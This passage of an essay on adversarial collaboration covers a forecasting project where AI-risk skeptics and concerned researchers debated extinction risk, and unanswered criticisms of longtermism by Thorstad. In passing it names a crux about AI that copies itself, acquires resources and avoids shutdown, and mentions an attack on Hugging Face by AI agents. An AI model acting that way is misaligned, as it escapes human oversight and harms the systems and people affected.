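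Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They had recruited 11 skeptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) who had put the risk of extinction below 1%. The other 11 participants were safety researchers and generalists with knowledge of AI, whom the organisers expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of this concerned group.

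The participants spent eight weeks arguing on a private forum and in one-to-one video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The organisers paid them by the hour. "Existential catastrophe" here meant extinction or a collapse of the economy or population lasting at least a million years, so an AI takeover that left many people alive might not count.

| Median answer | Skeptics | Concerned |
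|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before the project | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after the project | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The discussion contributed little even to the small convergence. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had responded to the newly released GPT-4. Only one of the six cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived.

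When the organisers asked both groups for the best arguments on each side, the skeptics' summaries of the concerned group's arguments closely resembled what that group said, and vice versa. This is the best evidence that misunderstanding is not the main cause of the dispute. However, the organisers judged the resemblance themselves and did not ask participants whether the other side had understood them. Some participants complained that it had not.

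The results also give little support to Solomon's fear that discussion entrenches people, since the groups did not move apart. They give more support to her worry about peer influence. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence.

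The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates the most. They and the organisers proposed about 250, and one of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said that a demonstration would move them. The concerned group would worry less if years passed without one. The organisers calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by 5%.

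The gain is small partly because of arithmetic. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% cannot consistently think they have more than a 10% chance of seeing evidence that would raise their estimate to 1%. If they thought they had a 20% chance of seeing such evidence, their estimate today would have to be at least 0.2%. A dramatic demonstration could still raise a skeptic's estimate a lot, but the skeptic doesn't expect to see one.

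The project did very well by Longino's standards because the two sides stated each other's arguments and named tests in advance. It left the main forecast in dispute, as did the November 2025 joint article by the AI 2027 and "AI as Normal Technology" teams. But most of the project's skeptics were anonymous forecasters, not academics defending published work. They had less reputation to protect than LeCun or Thorstad, so one might have expected them to change their minds more easily.

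In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in similar projects in other fields said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. By a loose standard the AI project did better, because 15 of its 22 participants changed their estimates for reasons other than fixing a typo. Most of these changes were tiny compared with the gap between the two sides. Some of the scholars in other fields had also run joint studies that showed when each theory held, but extinction cannot be studied by experiment. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025) later presented the project in the journal *Risk Analysis*, with a subtitle about the limits of the method.

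No published follow-up on the 2030 questions has turned up. The closest event to the one METR was supposed to look for is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which should interest skeptics who asked for real demonstrations. But the question was about agents that can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, so the attack alone does not answer it. The institute could ask the same 22 people for new estimates to see whether the skeptics respond to this kind of evidence as they said they would.

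According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary source, a September 2025 follow-up to the earlier tournament found that both groups had badly underestimated near-term progress. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that then happened. This is a reason to trust their forecasts of AI capabilities less, but it may not have changed their estimates of risk, since progress in many capabilities turned out to be a weak crux in the 2023 project.

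### Missing replies to Thorstad on longtermism

We can reduce the selection problem by starting with one critic's work and looking for replies to each part of it. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson answered Thorstad's paper on the singularity, and Tarsney answered his work on power-seeking. Thorstad has also criticised longtermism, the view that improving the far future is one of the most important things people can do. Longtermists have a strong reason to prevent extinction, which would rule out an enormous number of future lives.

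Thorstad thinks they overestimate that number. Preventing one kind of extinction leaves humanity exposed to the others, and populations may stop growing before they use up the available resources, because birth rates have fallen as countries have become richer. He also argues that people who think the risk is high have less reason to be longtermists. If the extinction risk is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to survive only about four more centuries, so getting through this century gains little. If the risk is 0.1%, humanity can expect to survive 999 more. A longtermist who thinks the risk is high today therefore has to believe the risk will later fall almost to zero, perhaps because a well-behaved superintelligence would remove the other dangers.

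In 2025 a user of the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether any leading organisation or longtermist had responded to the population arguments, beyond comments on the forum. The user saw little point in inviting serious criticism and then mostly ignoring it.

One commenter, who knows Thorstad, said that other people had refuted all his important arguments before he made them. On this view, experts skim a paper whose arguments have already been answered, see nothing new and move on, while newcomers find no reply to it and assume that none exists. The commenter's example was a paper in which Thorstad argues that longtermism applies to few decisions, partly because long-term effects are hard to predict. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill had already argued that a donation to asteroid monitoring does more than twice as much good in the long run as a donation to the best ordinary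 charity does in the short run. If they are right, the best use of a donated dollar always does most of its good in the far future, even if the effects of other projects are unpredictable.

One user objected that longtermists mostly prioritise AI risk, where effects are much harder to predict than an asteroid's path. Another suggested that asteroid monitoring may already have enough money, and that it achieves little if AI is likely to end or transform the world within decades. The first commenter accepted these as reasonable challenges to Greaves and MacAskill's premises, but said that Thorstad had not made them.

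An earlier text can satisfy the uptake norm, but only if someone says which criticism it answers, so that the critic can respond. The commenter did this for the paper about decisions, so that paper rates as "answered". But the original question was about future population, and the commenter did not identify an earlier answer to the argument from falling birth rates.

The other explanations were about people's circumstances. One user thought longtermism had lost momentum after a hostile public reception in 2022 and the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had funded longtermist causes. The first commenter thought FTX mattered little. By the time it was clear that Thorstad's arguments needed a reply, this commenter said, the few people who had developed the case for longtermism had mostly moved to other projects, mainly because AI was advancing faster than they had expected.

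No one can answer every critic, so these are understandable reasons for an individual philosopher to stay silent, but they are poor excuses for organisations that still rely on the claim. The user who asked the question said that 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, had committed itself almost entirely to AI risk, partly on longtermist grounds. Such an organisation could publish its assumptions about future risk, as another user asked longtermists to do. It could also try to show that its work on AI is worthwhile even counting only people alive today. If it succeeded, Thorstad's objections would matter much less.

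Thorstad had also not answered an objection that the first commenter emailed him in November, about his argument that pessimists should not be longtermists. When the commenter wrote again in February, Thorstad replied that he had been too busy to consider it. Even a complete count of published papers would leave out criticism sent by email, so nobody knows how much of it either side has ignored.
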